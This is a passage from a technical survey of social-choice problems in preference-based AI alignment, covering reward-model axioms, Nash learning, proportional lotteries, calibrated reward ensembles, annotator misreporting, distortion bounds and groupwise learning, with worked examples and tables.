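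More complex reward functions don't remove the problem either. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that unanimity can fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. For a polynomial of degree k, their counterexample uses k(k + 1) + 2 responses, so degree 2 needs 8 and degree 10 needs 112. More flexible reward functions require counterexamples with more responses, but developers usually have far more responses than that.

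Hollender and Kraiczy compare the problem to a limited budget. When people disagree about a pair, training penalizes a large gap between its scores, because the gap makes the prediction badly wrong for one side. Disagreement therefore limits how large the weights can become. Pairs whose features differ in a common direction, or by a large amount, have the most influence on how training uses this budget.

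As a remedy, Hollender and Kraiczy suggest that developers could select or reweight comparisons to approach an idealised dataset. In that dataset, the differences between the features of compared responses all have the same length and point in every direction equally often. Under some further assumptions, a linear reward trained on such data respects unanimity, though it can still disagree with majorities. They don't prove that reweighting a real dataset would be enough.

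Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge that large groups of annotators are rarely unanimous. They see their results as more relevant to training based on a few written principles, where each principle is treated as a voter. If the reward function violated unanimity in that setting, a response could be both less helpful and more toxic than another and still get a higher reward.

In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) measure how far a linear reward falls short. They add a separate correction to each response's score and find the smallest total correction that satisfies every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as cycles permit. For example, if three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward can rank them only in ascending or descending order of that feature, so it needs a correction to put the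 middle response first.

The corrections don't help with new responses, so Nasipuri and colleagues also developed a method that penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. On a dataset that records each annotator's preferences, the resulting reward violated about 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than a standard linear Bradley-Terry model. This helps majorities, but it doesn't give minorities more influence.

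### Richer features and hidden disagreement

If features cause these failures, better features might seem to be the answer. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, argue that they help in one way and hurt in another. They compare a reward model's loss with the loss of an ideal predictor that knows every vote share, and split the difference into two parts:

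- **Embedding loss** arises when the features make different responses look the same.
- **Agreement cost** arises when no set of scores can fit the votes among the responses that still look different.

Dong and colleagues illustrate this with the cycle in which every vote is two-thirds to one-third. Suppose two yes-or-no features describe the responses: x has only the first, y has only the second, and z has both. A model that uses only the first feature can't distinguish x from z. Averaging the votes over those two responses makes every vote 50%, which equal scores fit perfectly, so all the excess loss is embedding loss. A model that uses both features can distinguish all three responses, but no scores fit the cycle perfectly, so all the excess loss is agreement cost.

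The total error is about 0.057 per comparison of two different responses in both cases, so better features changed only the cause of the error.

Dong and colleagues prove that, as features become more detailed, a lower bound on embedding loss falls while a lower bound on agreement cost rises. They tested this on synthetic data, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgments of chatbot conversations. In each case, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose as they added dimensions to the features. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. They found a similar pattern with direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

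Adding features to a reward model can't raise its lowest achievable loss, because the extra ones can go unused. Any increase in total loss in these experiments must come from how the researchers fitted the scores or from limits on which scores were allowed. The stronger conclusion is that even perfect features can leave some error, because people's combined votes may not fit any single scale.

Training the features and the scores together doesn't necessarily find a good balance. In a synthetic test, Dong and colleagues alternated for ten rounds between fitting a reward and shifting the pool towards high-reward responses. The total excess loss increased over the rounds.

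### Replacing scores with a contest between policies

Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, trains a model to predict, for any two responses, what share of people would prefer the first, instead of giving each response a score. These predictions can form a cycle because they don't have to come from a single scale. The method then looks for a policy whose responses people prefer at least half the time against those of any other policy. In practice, the policy trains against opponents based on its own earlier versions.

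For one prompt with a fixed list of responses and no KL penalty, the result is a maximal lottery, an idea from voting theory. The theorem that guarantees an optimal mixed strategy in games like rock-paper-scissors also guarantees that a maximal lottery always exists. In the evenly split cycle, the lottery gives x, y and z a probability of one third each.

Uneven cycles show that this differs from proportionality. In Mishra's profile, x beats y by 10 percentage points, y beats z by 50, and z beats x by 40. When three responses form a cycle, the maximal lottery gives each a probability proportional to the margin between the other two.

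| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who rank it first | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| Random dictatorship | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| Reward model with no KL penalty | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Maximal lottery | 50% | 40% | 10% |

Unlike the reward model, the maximal lottery gives all three responses some probability. But z gets 10% of the probability although 25% of people rank it first, while x gets 50% although only 30% rank it first.

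Liu and colleagues prove that, when there are no ties, the maximal lottery puts all its probability on the Condorcet winner if one exists and mixes several responses otherwise. In the 100-person example, the Condorcet winner is b, and any policy that sometimes gives another response would lose to one that always gives b.

They present Nash learning as a way to preserve minority preferences, because Condorcet winners become rare in their model as the number of responses, n, grows. With three annotators, the chance that one exists falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, and it falls faster with larger panels. But this result again assumes that no response is much better than the others. If 51% of people have the same favourite, that response is a Condorcet winner and Nash learning gives it all the probability, whatever the other 49% prefer.

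A KL penalty would keep some probability on other responses, but how much would depend partly on the starting model. Halpern and colleagues report that Nash learning has the best possible worst-case guarantee on average utility among methods that use only anonymous comparisons. High average utility is a different goal from proportional influence.

Neither method can achieve intersectional proportionality in general, because both use only the overall vote on each pair. Consider a second population in which 52 people rank the four responses b, a, d, c and the other 48 rank them in reverse. Every head-to-head vote count is the same as in the original example. Random dictatorship would give b 52% and c 48% in this population, but would give all four responses some probability in the original. Any method that uses only the overall votes must assign the same probabilities in both populations, so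 it can't give both the right proportions. To tell the populations apart, a developer needs to know which judgments came from the same person or group.

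## Proofs and tests of policies that aim at population shares

Random dictatorship gives each response a probability equal to its share of first choices, but researchers can't determine those shares from comparisons pooled from many annotators. They have therefore looked for policies that guarantee each group some fraction of its share, and for small sets of reward functions that rank responses differently from each other as often as people do.

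### What pooled comparisons hide

In the 100-person example, all the young prefer a and b to c and d, and all the old prefer the reverse, so the four votes that compare a or b with c or d depend only on age. The other two votes depend only on region, because every northerner prefers a to b and c to d, and every southerner prefers the reverse. Together, the six votes show only that 52% of people are young and 48% are northern.

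Let t be the number of young northerners. Then there are 52 − t young southerners, 48 − t old northerners and t old southerners. Every value of t from 0 to 48 produces the same six votes. The original population has t = 12, the earlier population with only two rankings has t = 0, and a third, very different population has t = 36.

| Cell | Favourite | Original population | Another population with the same votes |
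|---|---|---|---|
| Young northerners | a | 12 | 36 |
| Young southerners | b | 40 | 16 |
| Old northerners | c | 36 | 12 |
| Old southerners | d | 12 | 36 |

Response b should get 40% in one population and 16% in the other. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help tell the two populations apart, because their exact vote shares are identical.

This derivation relies on the four rankings in the example, where each vote happens to follow age or region, but the general result doesn't need such a pattern. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, give a case with three responses. In one population, a third of people hold each of the rankings xyz, yxz and zxy. In the other, two-thirds hold xyz and one-third hold zyx. Both populations prefer x to y, x to z and y to z by two-thirds to one-third, yet a third of the first population ranks y first and nobody in the second does.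 With four responses, there are 24 possible rankings but only six pairwise vote shares from which to work out how many people hold each. According to Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, infinitely many mixtures of preferences can produce the same votes, so no algorithm can recover the true one.

The problem disappears when there are only two responses, because each response's share of the vote is the share of people who prefer it. Linking each person's judgments also helps. In the 100-person example, two linked comparisons per person would be enough, because comparing a with b reveals the person's region and comparing a with c reveals their age. Developers can also record group memberships directly, as in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), which compares a group-conditioned policy with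 a single lottery for everyone.

### A guaranteed fraction of each share

Kim and colleagues ask how close a policy can get to population shares using pooled comparisons alone. They treat people with the same favourite response as a group and propose two axioms:

- **Population-proportional alignment.** The probability of each response is at least some guaranteed fraction of the share of people who rank it first. A fraction of 1 means exact proportionality.
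- **Population-bounded manipulability.** However a group misreports its preferences, the probability of its favourite stays below a limit that rises in a straight line with the group's true share. The limit reaches 100% only for a group that includes everybody.

Random dictatorship fully satisfies both axioms, but Nash learning and optimizing a reward model without a KL penalty violate them both, because either method can put all the probability on a response with only a small lead.

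The method starts from an upper limit on the size of each group, where a group is the people who rank a given response y first. These people prefer y to every other response, so their share of the population can't exceed u(y), the share who chose y in its worst head-to-head vote. The method gives each response a probability proportional to u.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst head-to-head share, u | 48% | 52% | 48% | 48% |
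| Probability | 24.5% | 26.5% | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| People who rank it first | 12% | 40% | 36% | 12% |
| Probability divided by share | 2.04 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 2.04 |

Response b gets about two-thirds of its due share and c gets a slightly larger fraction of its own, while a and d get twice theirs. The policy is close to marginal proportionality by age and region, with the young having 51% of the influence and northerners 49%, but it is far from intersectional proportionality.

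The developer can calculate a guaranteed minimum without knowing the true shares. Since no group is larger than its u, each response gets at least its share divided by the sum of all the u values. Here the sum is 1.96, so each response gets at least 51% of its share. The policy falls to this minimum when t = 0.

Kim and colleagues also prove a limit on every method that uses only pooled comparisons. Suppose there are M responses and every vote is a tie. Any method must then give some response a probability of 1/M or less. But the same ties could arise if half the population ranked that response first and the other half ranked it last. Its supporters would then get at most 2/M of their share. So no method can guarantee more than 2/M of a group's share in every population, which is 50% with four responses, 10% with 20 and 2% with 100.

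Their method always achieves at least this much. The share of the population that prefers y to z and the share that prefers z to y add up to 1, so any two u values add up to at most 1, and all M values add up to at most M/2. The guarantee improves when few responses are serious contenders. If every response except two loses unanimously to some other response, the policy matches the population shares exactly.

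As with Borda scores, paraphrases can change the result. If the pool contains two paraphrases of b and people choose between them at random, each has a u of 50%, and together they get 41% of the probability instead of b's original 26.5%. Four paraphrases together get 58%.

The method also can't always choose a Condorcet winner. If 60% of people prefer y to z, a rule that always picks the Condorcet winner gives y every time, so the other 40% never get the response they prefer. That violates proportional alignment at any guaranteed fraction above zero. Kim and colleagues offer a compromise that makes a response's probability proportional to u × exp(s × u). At s = 0 this is the original method, and as s grows the probability concentrates on the response with the highest u, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one. In the 100-person example, the probability of b is 35% at s = 10 and 95%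 at s = 100.

### Tests with films and language models

Kim and colleagues first tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, from which they drew 100,000 comparisons per trial. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, on three simulated populations. In one, 1,000 simulated people ranked ten colours. In the other two, 80% of people wanted one kind of answer and 20% wanted another. The answers differed in expertise (for a schoolchild or a doctoral student) in one of these populations and in style (friendly or unfriendly) in the other.

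The table shows the version with s = 0. The win rate is how often people prefer the policy's choice to a random film or to the original model's answer. The other measure is the lowest ratio of probability to population share across the groups. The comparison method for films is a reward model without a KL penalty, and for the language model it is direct preference optimisation.

| Test | Win rate, proportional method | Lowest ratio, proportional method | Win rate, comparison | Lowest ratio, comparison |
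|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 60% | 0.49 | 78% | 0 |
| Colours | 62% | 0.09 | 86% | 0 |
| Expertise | 76% | 0.14 | 77% | 0.13 |
| Style | 84% | 0.50 | 85% | 0.38 |

The film test supports the theory. The average u was 0.189, which implies a guarantee of about 26% for 20 films, and the worst-served group did considerably better than that. However, the win rate dropped substantially. Some drop is unavoidable because a proportional policy is designed to give some probability to less popular films.

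The language model results are weaker. With ten colours and exact vote shares, the method guarantees every group at least 20% of its share, but the fine-tuned model gave the worst-served group only 9% of its share. Missing information about the population can't explain that gap, so it must come from the training. The tests of expertise and style have only two kinds of answer, so the shares can be worked out from the votes, and an ideal policy would have a ratio of 1. On expertise, the method barely improved on ordinary training. GPT-4.1 classified the answers in both tests, and Kim and colleagues say noise in its classifications obscured the effect of s.

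A language model can't look up u in a table, so training has two stages. In the first, a model learns to select, for each response, the rival most likely to beat it. The loss penalises it for selecting rivals that lost to that response. In the second, the policy learns to match the probabilities implied by the resulting estimates of u. Errors in the first stage carry over into the second. Training takes about as much compute as standard RLHF.

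### Several reward functions instead of one

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues replace the single reward function with a weighted ensemble of reward functions. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses y and z, the total weight of the functions that score y above z equals the fraction of annotators who prefer y to z. Its calibration error is the average squared difference between that weight and that fraction. The developer trains a separate policy on each function and can then draw one policy for each reply according to the weights, show users several answers, or let them pick a policy.

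An ensemble of reward functions can reproduce a Condorcet cycle, which a single reward function cannot. For example, three equally weighted functions that rank the responses xyz, yzx and zxy match a vote in which two-thirds prefer x to y, two-thirds prefer y to z, and two-thirds prefer z to x.

But pairwise comparisons don't determine how many people rank each response first, so even a perfectly calibrated ensemble can get those shares wrong. In the 100-person example, two functions are enough for perfect calibration. One, with a weight of 52%, ranks the responses b, a, d, c. The other, with a weight of 48%, ranks them c, d, a, b. If each policy gives its function's top response, this ensemble produces the earlier lottery that never gives 24 people their favourite. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest asking annotators for rankings, or for the best of several responses.

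For one prompt with m responses, m(m − 1)/2 + 1 functions are always enough for a perfectly calibrated ensemble, which is seven for four responses. But finding one is NP-hard, even if the developer knows every vote share exactly. A fast method could also order a list of items while breaking as few "this before that" instructions as possible, which is known to be hard.

A small number of functions is enough for approximate calibration. The proof draws k annotators at random and gives each one's reward function a weight of 1/k. If a fraction p of the population prefers y to z, the fraction among the k annotators has a variance of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The mean squared error, averaged over random draws, is therefore also at most 1/(4k), so at least one set of k functions has an error no larger than that. For an error of ε, 1/(4ε) functions, rounded up, are enough. For example,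 25 functions are enough for an error of 0.01, which corresponds to a typical gap of ten percentage points, however many annotators there are.

The average error can be low even when a small group is left out. If the developer draws eight annotators from the 100-person population, there is a 36% chance that none of them is a young northerner. The proof also shows only that a good ensemble exists, and it relies on people's complete preferences, which the developer doesn't have.

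A calibrated ensemble might include a function whose choices are extreme. Halpern and colleagues measure this by how often a function's choice differs from a random annotator's on a random comparison. They call a function an outlier if this rate exceeds a chosen multiple of the lowest achievable rate, plus a margin that shrinks as the calibration error does. With a multiple of 5, outliers can hold at most a quarter of the ensemble's weight, and removing them changes each predicted vote by at most 25 percentage points. The developer can find outliers using only the ensemble.

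This safeguard works where most people agree. In the 100-person example, the rate of disagreement can only range from 48% to 52%, so no function could be an outlier even with a multiple of 2. Functions that represent large minorities are therefore safe from removal, but a small group with unusual views in an otherwise united population could lose its only function.

In practice, Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble one function at a time:

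1. They train a reward model to predict the fraction of annotators who prefer each response, instead of the majority's verdict.
2. They subtract the ensemble's prediction from the observed fraction for each comparison, and train another reward model on what remains.
3. They add it to the ensemble, adjust all the weights to minimise the error, and return to the second step.

They tested this with ensembles of up to eight reward models based on Llama 3 8B, using four datasets with several judgments per comparison. Three datasets used human annotators and had between 3,217 and 21,000 comparisons each. The fourth used ten reward models as simulated annotators and had 263,256 comparisons. On prompts outside the training data, ensembles of two to four models had a lower calibration error than any single function that always sided with the majority could achieve. The improvement levelled off at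 around six models.

That benchmark is easy to beat. A function that always sides with the majority has an error of 0.0625 on a vote of 75 to 25, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict 75% and have no error. The benchmark is fair only for a strongly optimised policy, which would give the majority's choice nearly every time. Small numbers of annotators also limit what the test can show. With four annotators and a true split of 75 to 25, even a perfect ensemble would have an average measured error of 0.047.

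The reward models ranked responses differently, but on questions about religion or capitalism, the answers each model ranked highest out of 100 differed mainly in tone and emphasis. All five answers shown for a question about whether the Bible is factual were cautious and neutral. The ensembles captured some variety, but these examples don't show that they represent firmly opposed camps.

### Compressing many rankings into a few

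If annotators provide complete rankings, the first-choice shares are known and the remaining problem is to keep the ensemble small. Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, study how to summarise n rankings with k rankings, where each of the k counts equally. As with committees, n/k people deserve one ranking. They define three standards, which apply to every whole number t up to k:

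- **Positional proportionality.** If t × n/k people place a response in their top ℓ, at least t of the new rankings do too.
- **Pairwise proportionality.** If t × n/k people prefer y to z, at least t of the new rankings do too.
- **Proportionality for solid coalitions.** If t × n/k people place the same set of responses above all the others, in any order, at least t of the new rankings do too.

A fast algorithm can always satisfy the first standard, and another can always satisfy the third. The third is the most useful for population shares, because a single favourite response counts as a set. With k = 9 in the 100-person example, every 11.1 people deserve one ranking, so at least one ranking must start with a, three with b, three with c and one with d. Drawing one of the nine rankings at random for each reply comes close to intersectional proportionality. But with k = 8, a ranking requires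 12.5 people, and the standard guarantees nothing to the two cells of 12 people.

The algorithm treats each ranking as a path that starts from the empty set and adds one response at a time, so b, a, d, c passes through the sets {b}, {a, b} and {a, b, d}. If every person sends k/n units of flow along their own path, the total flow through each set equals its supporters' exact claim. Under a standard theorem on networks, this flow can be replaced by one in whole units that still gives each set at least its claim rounded down. Each of the k units then follows a single path, which gives one of the k rankings.

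Pairwise proportionality can fail for any k of at least 2 when there are at least k + 2 people. The simplest counterexample in the paper compresses four rankings into two and needs 24 responses. A computer search found no counterexample of that size with seven or fewer responses, so failures may be rare in small cases. Perfectly calibrated ensembles still exist because they can have unequal weights and more functions.

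Halpern and colleagues prove that pairwise proportionality is always achievable for two kinds of one-dimensional disagreement. Rankings are single-peaked if the responses can be placed on a line so that each person likes them less the further they are from that person's favourite in either direction. Rankings are single-crossing if the people can be placed on a line so that opinion on each pair of responses switches at most once along it. The rankings in the 100-person example are not single-peaked, because each of the four responses is somebody's last choice and only the two at the ends of a line could be. They are not single-crossing either, because age decides some votes, region decides others, and all four combinations of age and region occur. Overlapping groups can easily produce this pattern, so the two results may not cover the populations where they would be most useful.

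In this example, pairwise proportionality is achievable anyway, but it doesn't protect the small cells. Copies of just b, a, d, c and c, d, a, b satisfy it for any k, as they did for calibration.

### Misreporting preferences

A group can gain influence by giving false answers. Kim and colleagues describe a population in which 30% of people rank three responses xyz, 45% rank them yxz and 25% rank them zxy. In Borda points per 100 people, x has 130, y has 120 and z has 50, so a policy trained on the reward model with no KL penalty always gives x. If y's supporters pretend to rank x last, the totals become 85 for x, 120 for y and 95 for z, and the policy always gives y.

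| Rule | Probability of x, y, z with honest answers | Probability of x, y, z after misreporting |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model with no KL penalty | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 100%, 0% |
| Probability proportional to u | 44%, 36%, 20% | 30%, 45%, 25% |
| Random dictatorship | 30%, 45%, 25% | 30%, 45%, 25% |

The proportional method limits how much a group can gain by misreporting. A group with a population share of w can raise its favourite's probability to at most u/(u + 1 − w), which here is exactly 45%. This limit is never more than halfway between the group's share and 100%. In the film test, one group's misreporting raised its favourite's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under a standard reward model, 1.2 under Nash learning and less than 0.1 under the proportional method with s = 1.

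These figures count only first choices, so they can overstate the incentive to lie. In the 100-person example, young southerners could raise b from 26.5% to 42% by reporting the ranking b, c, d, a, but this would also raise c, their true last choice, from 24.5% to 39%.

Random dictatorship gives people no reason to misreport their preferences. A person's answer doesn't affect who is drawn, and it matters only if that person is drawn, in which case naming their true favourite gives them the best result. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem that Allan Gibbard published in 1977. The theorem shows that if people may have any preferences, the only rules that reward honesty and respect unanimous wishes are random dictatorships, possibly with unequal chances of being drawn.

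Wojtowicz and colleagues study a narrower setting, where each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features and every decision is a choice between two responses. Other honest rules exist in this setting, such as deciding each choice by a separate vote. They also prove that one model that answers at random with suitable frequencies can give each person the same expected benefit as a random dictatorship, or come as close to it as the developer likes, so the developer doesn't need a separate model for each person.

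Standard training can produce such a model under three conditions: the training comparisons resemble the decisions the model will face, each labeller is equally likely to judge any of them, and the labellers' answers are consistent. Using the reward model directly as a set of probabilities then has the same expected effect as drawing a labeller at random. This equivalence doesn't extend to choices among more than two responses, as the earlier policy with β = 1 and four responses showed.

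Random dictatorship ignores how much people care. If 99 people slightly prefer y and one person urgently needs z, it chooses y 99% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no upper limit on how far total welfare can fall short of the best policy's. The loss was limited in their tests on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses, where such extreme patterns didn't arise. Honesty is also safe only if the chances of being drawn don't depend on what people report. Someone who could register twice, or claim membership of a group with extra weight, would still gain.

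### Serving views that most people reject

A policy that follows population shares will sometimes give an answer that most people dislike. In the 100-person example, random dictatorship gives a random user their last choice 32% of the time. Always giving b does slightly worse on this measure, since 36% of people rank b last, but it gives 40% their favourite, compared with 32% under random dictatorship. The problem is worse when a view has few supporters and many opponents. If 2% of people favour a response that everyone else ranks last, one reply in 50 will contain it, and almost everyone who receives it will be unhappy.

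Excluding every response that a majority rejects could bring back majority rule. If people in the example approve only their top two responses, the 52 young people reject both c and d. Excluding c and d would leave the 48 old people with no response they approve.

An alternative is to protect individuals from harm instead of counting opponents. Wojtowicz and colleagues maximise total welfare subject to a minimum for each person. They tested this on the preferences of 2,387 annotators over language model responses. Under standard training, random dictatorship and pure welfare maximisation, some annotators were worse off than if the model had chosen between responses at random. Minimums removed the worst outcomes, but average welfare fell as the minimums rose, mostly because of a few people whose wishes conflicted with everyone else's. A developer needs to know each person's preferences to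 set these minimums.

Another approach is to divide decisions instead of probability. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) studies rules that rank options by a single set of feature weights. With two features, the weights are a direction on a plane. If options differ in every direction equally often, two directions disagree on a fraction of comparisons equal to the angle between them divided by 180°. Suppose that 70% of people share one direction and the other 30% share a direction 120° away. A rule whose direction is 36° from the majority's, towards the minority's, agrees with the majority on 70% of the comparisons that divide the groups and with the minority on 30%. In simulations with majorities of 51% to 95%, the angular mean, which averages directions, gave both groups at least their proportional share of agreement at every angle between them. This measure counts comparisons on which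 everybody agrees, so it is easy to satisfy when the groups are close together, and all the rules tested satisfied it at angles up to 90°.

This kind of compromise suits a long series of choices, such as which deliveries a food charity should make first. It is less helpful for a single question about religion or politics, where an answer halfway between two others may satisfy nobody. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues say that pairwise calibration may not be appropriate for highly contested or sensitive issues, where a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

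A developer can also screen responses for accuracy and safety, then apply random dictatorship to those that pass. If a person's favourite response failed, their share would go to their next choice among the responses that passed. Nobody would gain by lying as long as the screening didn't depend on their reports. However, the proportions would hold only among the responses that passed, and whoever wrote the screening rules would have more influence than any group of annotators.

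## Proofs and tests of policies that read group membership

A lottery that is the same for everybody has to divide probability between the responses that different groups prefer. In the 100-person example, every percentage point given to b must be taken from a, c or d. A policy that reads the user's group membership can avoid part of this conflict, for instance by giving b to young users and c to old ones. An algorithm published in October 2026 learns such a policy from one comparison per person, with a guarantee that holds for every listed group at once, even if the groups overlap. The guarantee concerns average utility, so its value depends on how much can be inferred about utility from comparisons.

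### How much comparisons reveal about utility

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, judge training methods by their distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy learned from comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that people get half the utility they could have had. In their model, each person gives each response a utility u between 0 and 1, and prefers y to z with probability

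1 / (1 + exp(−η × (u(y) − u(z))))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to one person instead of the whole population. The larger η is, the more reliably people choose the response they like better.

Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose η is 5, and about 20% of people value response a at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 80% value a at 0 and everything else at 0.1. Members of the minority choose a over another response 99% of the time. The majority cares much less, so its members choose the other response only 62% of the time. As a result, every vote is a tie, even though the average utility of a is 0.20 and that of every other response is 0.08. If there are many responses, a method that has only these votes to go on will almost certainly pick something other than a, which gives a distortion of about 2.5.

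This happens because the probability in the formula rises less steeply as the difference in utility grows. In this example, a utility difference of 1 affects a person's vote only four times as much as a difference of 0.1. If the probability rose in a straight line, votes would measure differences in average utility exactly.

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

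D = (η/2) × (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η))

Nash learning achieves exactly this guarantee. Standard training with no KL limit has a guarantee between D and D², and for large η it is no better than about η.

| η | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | D | D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

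More reliable choices make the problem worse because noise in the votes carries information about how much people care. If people who barely care choose almost at random, the vote shares reflect that, but if everybody always picks the response they like better, the shares show only how many people are on each side. Developers could collect other evidence of intensity, and Halpern and colleagues mention the time people take to answer and linked comparisons from the same person.

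The proof for Nash learning starts with a person comparing two responses, whose utilities u and v can take any values between 0 and 1. The chance that the person prefers the first response, minus one half, is at most (η/4) × (u − v/D). Let u come from the Nash policy and v from the policy with the highest average utility, and average both sides over people. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against any permitted policy, so the average of the left-hand side is at least zero. The Nash policy's average utility is therefore at least 1/D of the highest average. The proof also holds when both policies must stay close to the starting model.

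Standard training can do much worse when it has to stay close to the starting model. Let η be 10, and suppose one person in 1,000 values b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Response b beats c in about 0.10% of comparisons, and a beats c in about 0.06%. If c appears in comparisons 2,000 times as often as a or b, almost all the evidence about a and b comes from comparisons with c, so the reward model scores b above a. If the starting model almost never gives c, and the KL limit keeps c rare, training can only shift probability from a to b, even though the average utility of a is 100 times that of b. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion in such cases can grow exponentially with η.

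*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces this exponential growth to the mismatch between the responses people compare and the responses the starting model gives. Without that mismatch, a version of standard training that caps extreme rewards has distortion within a constant factor of the best possible. The mismatch is easiest to avoid when people compare the starting model's own responses. It is harder to check whether a recipe such as Rufus-Air, which reuses another team's reward model, avoids it.

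### One specialist for each group

A policy can have low distortion for the population and still serve a group within it badly. Suppose the people in the 100-person example value their first choice at 1, second at 0.67, third at 0.33 and last at 0. Always giving b, as Nash learning does, is then the best fixed lottery for the population as a whole, but it serves the old very badly.

| Group | Average utility if everyone gets b | Average utility under the group's own best fixed lottery | Average utility if the young get b and the old get c |
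|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Young | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Old | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| North | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| South | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

For every group, the policy in the last column does at least as well as that group's best fixed lottery. It does better for northerners because a fixed lottery treats them all alike, while this policy gives young and old northerners different responses.

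Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, aim to learn policies like this from comparisons. If groups didn't overlap, a developer could run Nash learning on each one separately. But in the example, training on young people alone produces b and training on northerners alone produces c, and a young northerner can receive only one lottery. Training separately on each cell avoids this conflict, but leaves few annotators in each because K groups can create up to 2^K cells. Ten yes-or-no attributes can create 1,024.

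Their algorithm, groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF), keeps one specialist for each group. A specialist consists of a lottery and a weight. For each person in the training data, the algorithm does the following:

1. It mixes the lotteries of that person's groups according to their weights.
2. It shows the person two responses and records which one they prefer.
3. It gives the preferred response a positive score and the other a negative score, scaled so that the average score of the mixture is exactly zero.
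4. It raises the weight of each of the person's specialists whose lottery has an average score above zero, and lowers the weight of those below zero.
5. It shifts the lotteries of all these specialists towards the preferred response, within the KL limit. Specialists for other groups stay as they were.

Suppose the specialist for the young gives b 60% and c 20%, the specialist for the north gives b 20% and c 60%, and they have equal weight. A young northerner's mixture then gives b and c 40% each. If the pair was chosen at random and this person prefers b to c, then b scores 0.4 and c scores −0.4. The specialist for the young scores 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16 and gains weight, while the specialist for the north scores −0.16 and loses weight. Both lotteries also move towards b, but comparisons from the 36 old northerners, who prefer c, move the northern lottery back towards c.

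After training, a new user gets the average of the mixtures that the algorithm would have given in each round to someone with the same group memberships. This works even for a combination of groups that never appeared in the training data.

### The guarantee for every group

Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no permitted fixed lottery would beat the learned policy by more than a certain margin within any listed group. The margin is the lottery's chance of winning a comparison minus its chance of losing. With enough data, it shrinks in proportion to

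√((τ + log K) / (T × p))

where K is the number of groups, T is the number of comparisons, p is the group's share of the population and τ is the KL limit. This leaves out some constants and slowly growing terms.

The full formula requires about 1.4 million comparisons to get the margin down to ten percentage points for a group with 14% of the population, assuming four responses, six groups, a τ of 0.5 and 95% confidence. Going from six groups to 1,000 only doubles this number, as does halving the group's share of the population.

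The utility guarantee follows by the same argument as for Nash learning. As the number of comparisons grows, the distortion bound for every group approaches D. If η is 5, each group gets at least 39% of the average utility of its own best fixed lottery. No method can guarantee more in the worst case, because group membership might be unrelated to what people want.

A better bound applies to groups whose members mostly agree. It uses the gap between the average utility members would get if each received their own favourite and the average utility of the group's best fixed lottery. With enough data, GLHF loses at most D − 1 times this gap. For the young in the example, the gap is 1 − 0.92 = 0.08. With η at 5, their average utility is at least 0.81, whereas the general bound guarantees only 0.36. If all members of a group share a favourite and the KL limit allows the policy to give it every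 time, the group's distortion approaches 1.

### Multigroup learning

The idea behind GLHF comes from multigroup learning, the search for a single predictor that is nearly as accurate on each of many overlapping groups as the best predictor for that group alone. Blum and Lykouris (2019), in *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, argue that this is often a better goal than equal accuracy, because a developer can equalize accuracy by deliberately making worse predictions for a well-served group. They give each group a prediction rule that applies only to its members, then combine the rules that apply to each person. Each group does about as well as it would with its own rule, so it has little to gain from leaving to set up its own service.

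They also prove that some objectives make this impossible. Suppose two groups of loan applicants share two people who look identical, although one will repay and the other won't. The first group's 98 other members will all repay, and the second group's 98 other members will all default. Each group judges a rule by averaging the share of its good applicants who are refused and the share of its bad applicants who are approved.

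For the first group, refusing both shared applicants gives an average error of 0.5%, because it wrongly refuses one good applicant out of 99. Approving both gives 50%, because it wrongly approves the group's only bad applicant. The second group's figures are the reverse. Whatever the lender does, at least one group has an average error of 25% or more. Average utility avoids this problem because each person counts equally in every group they belong to.

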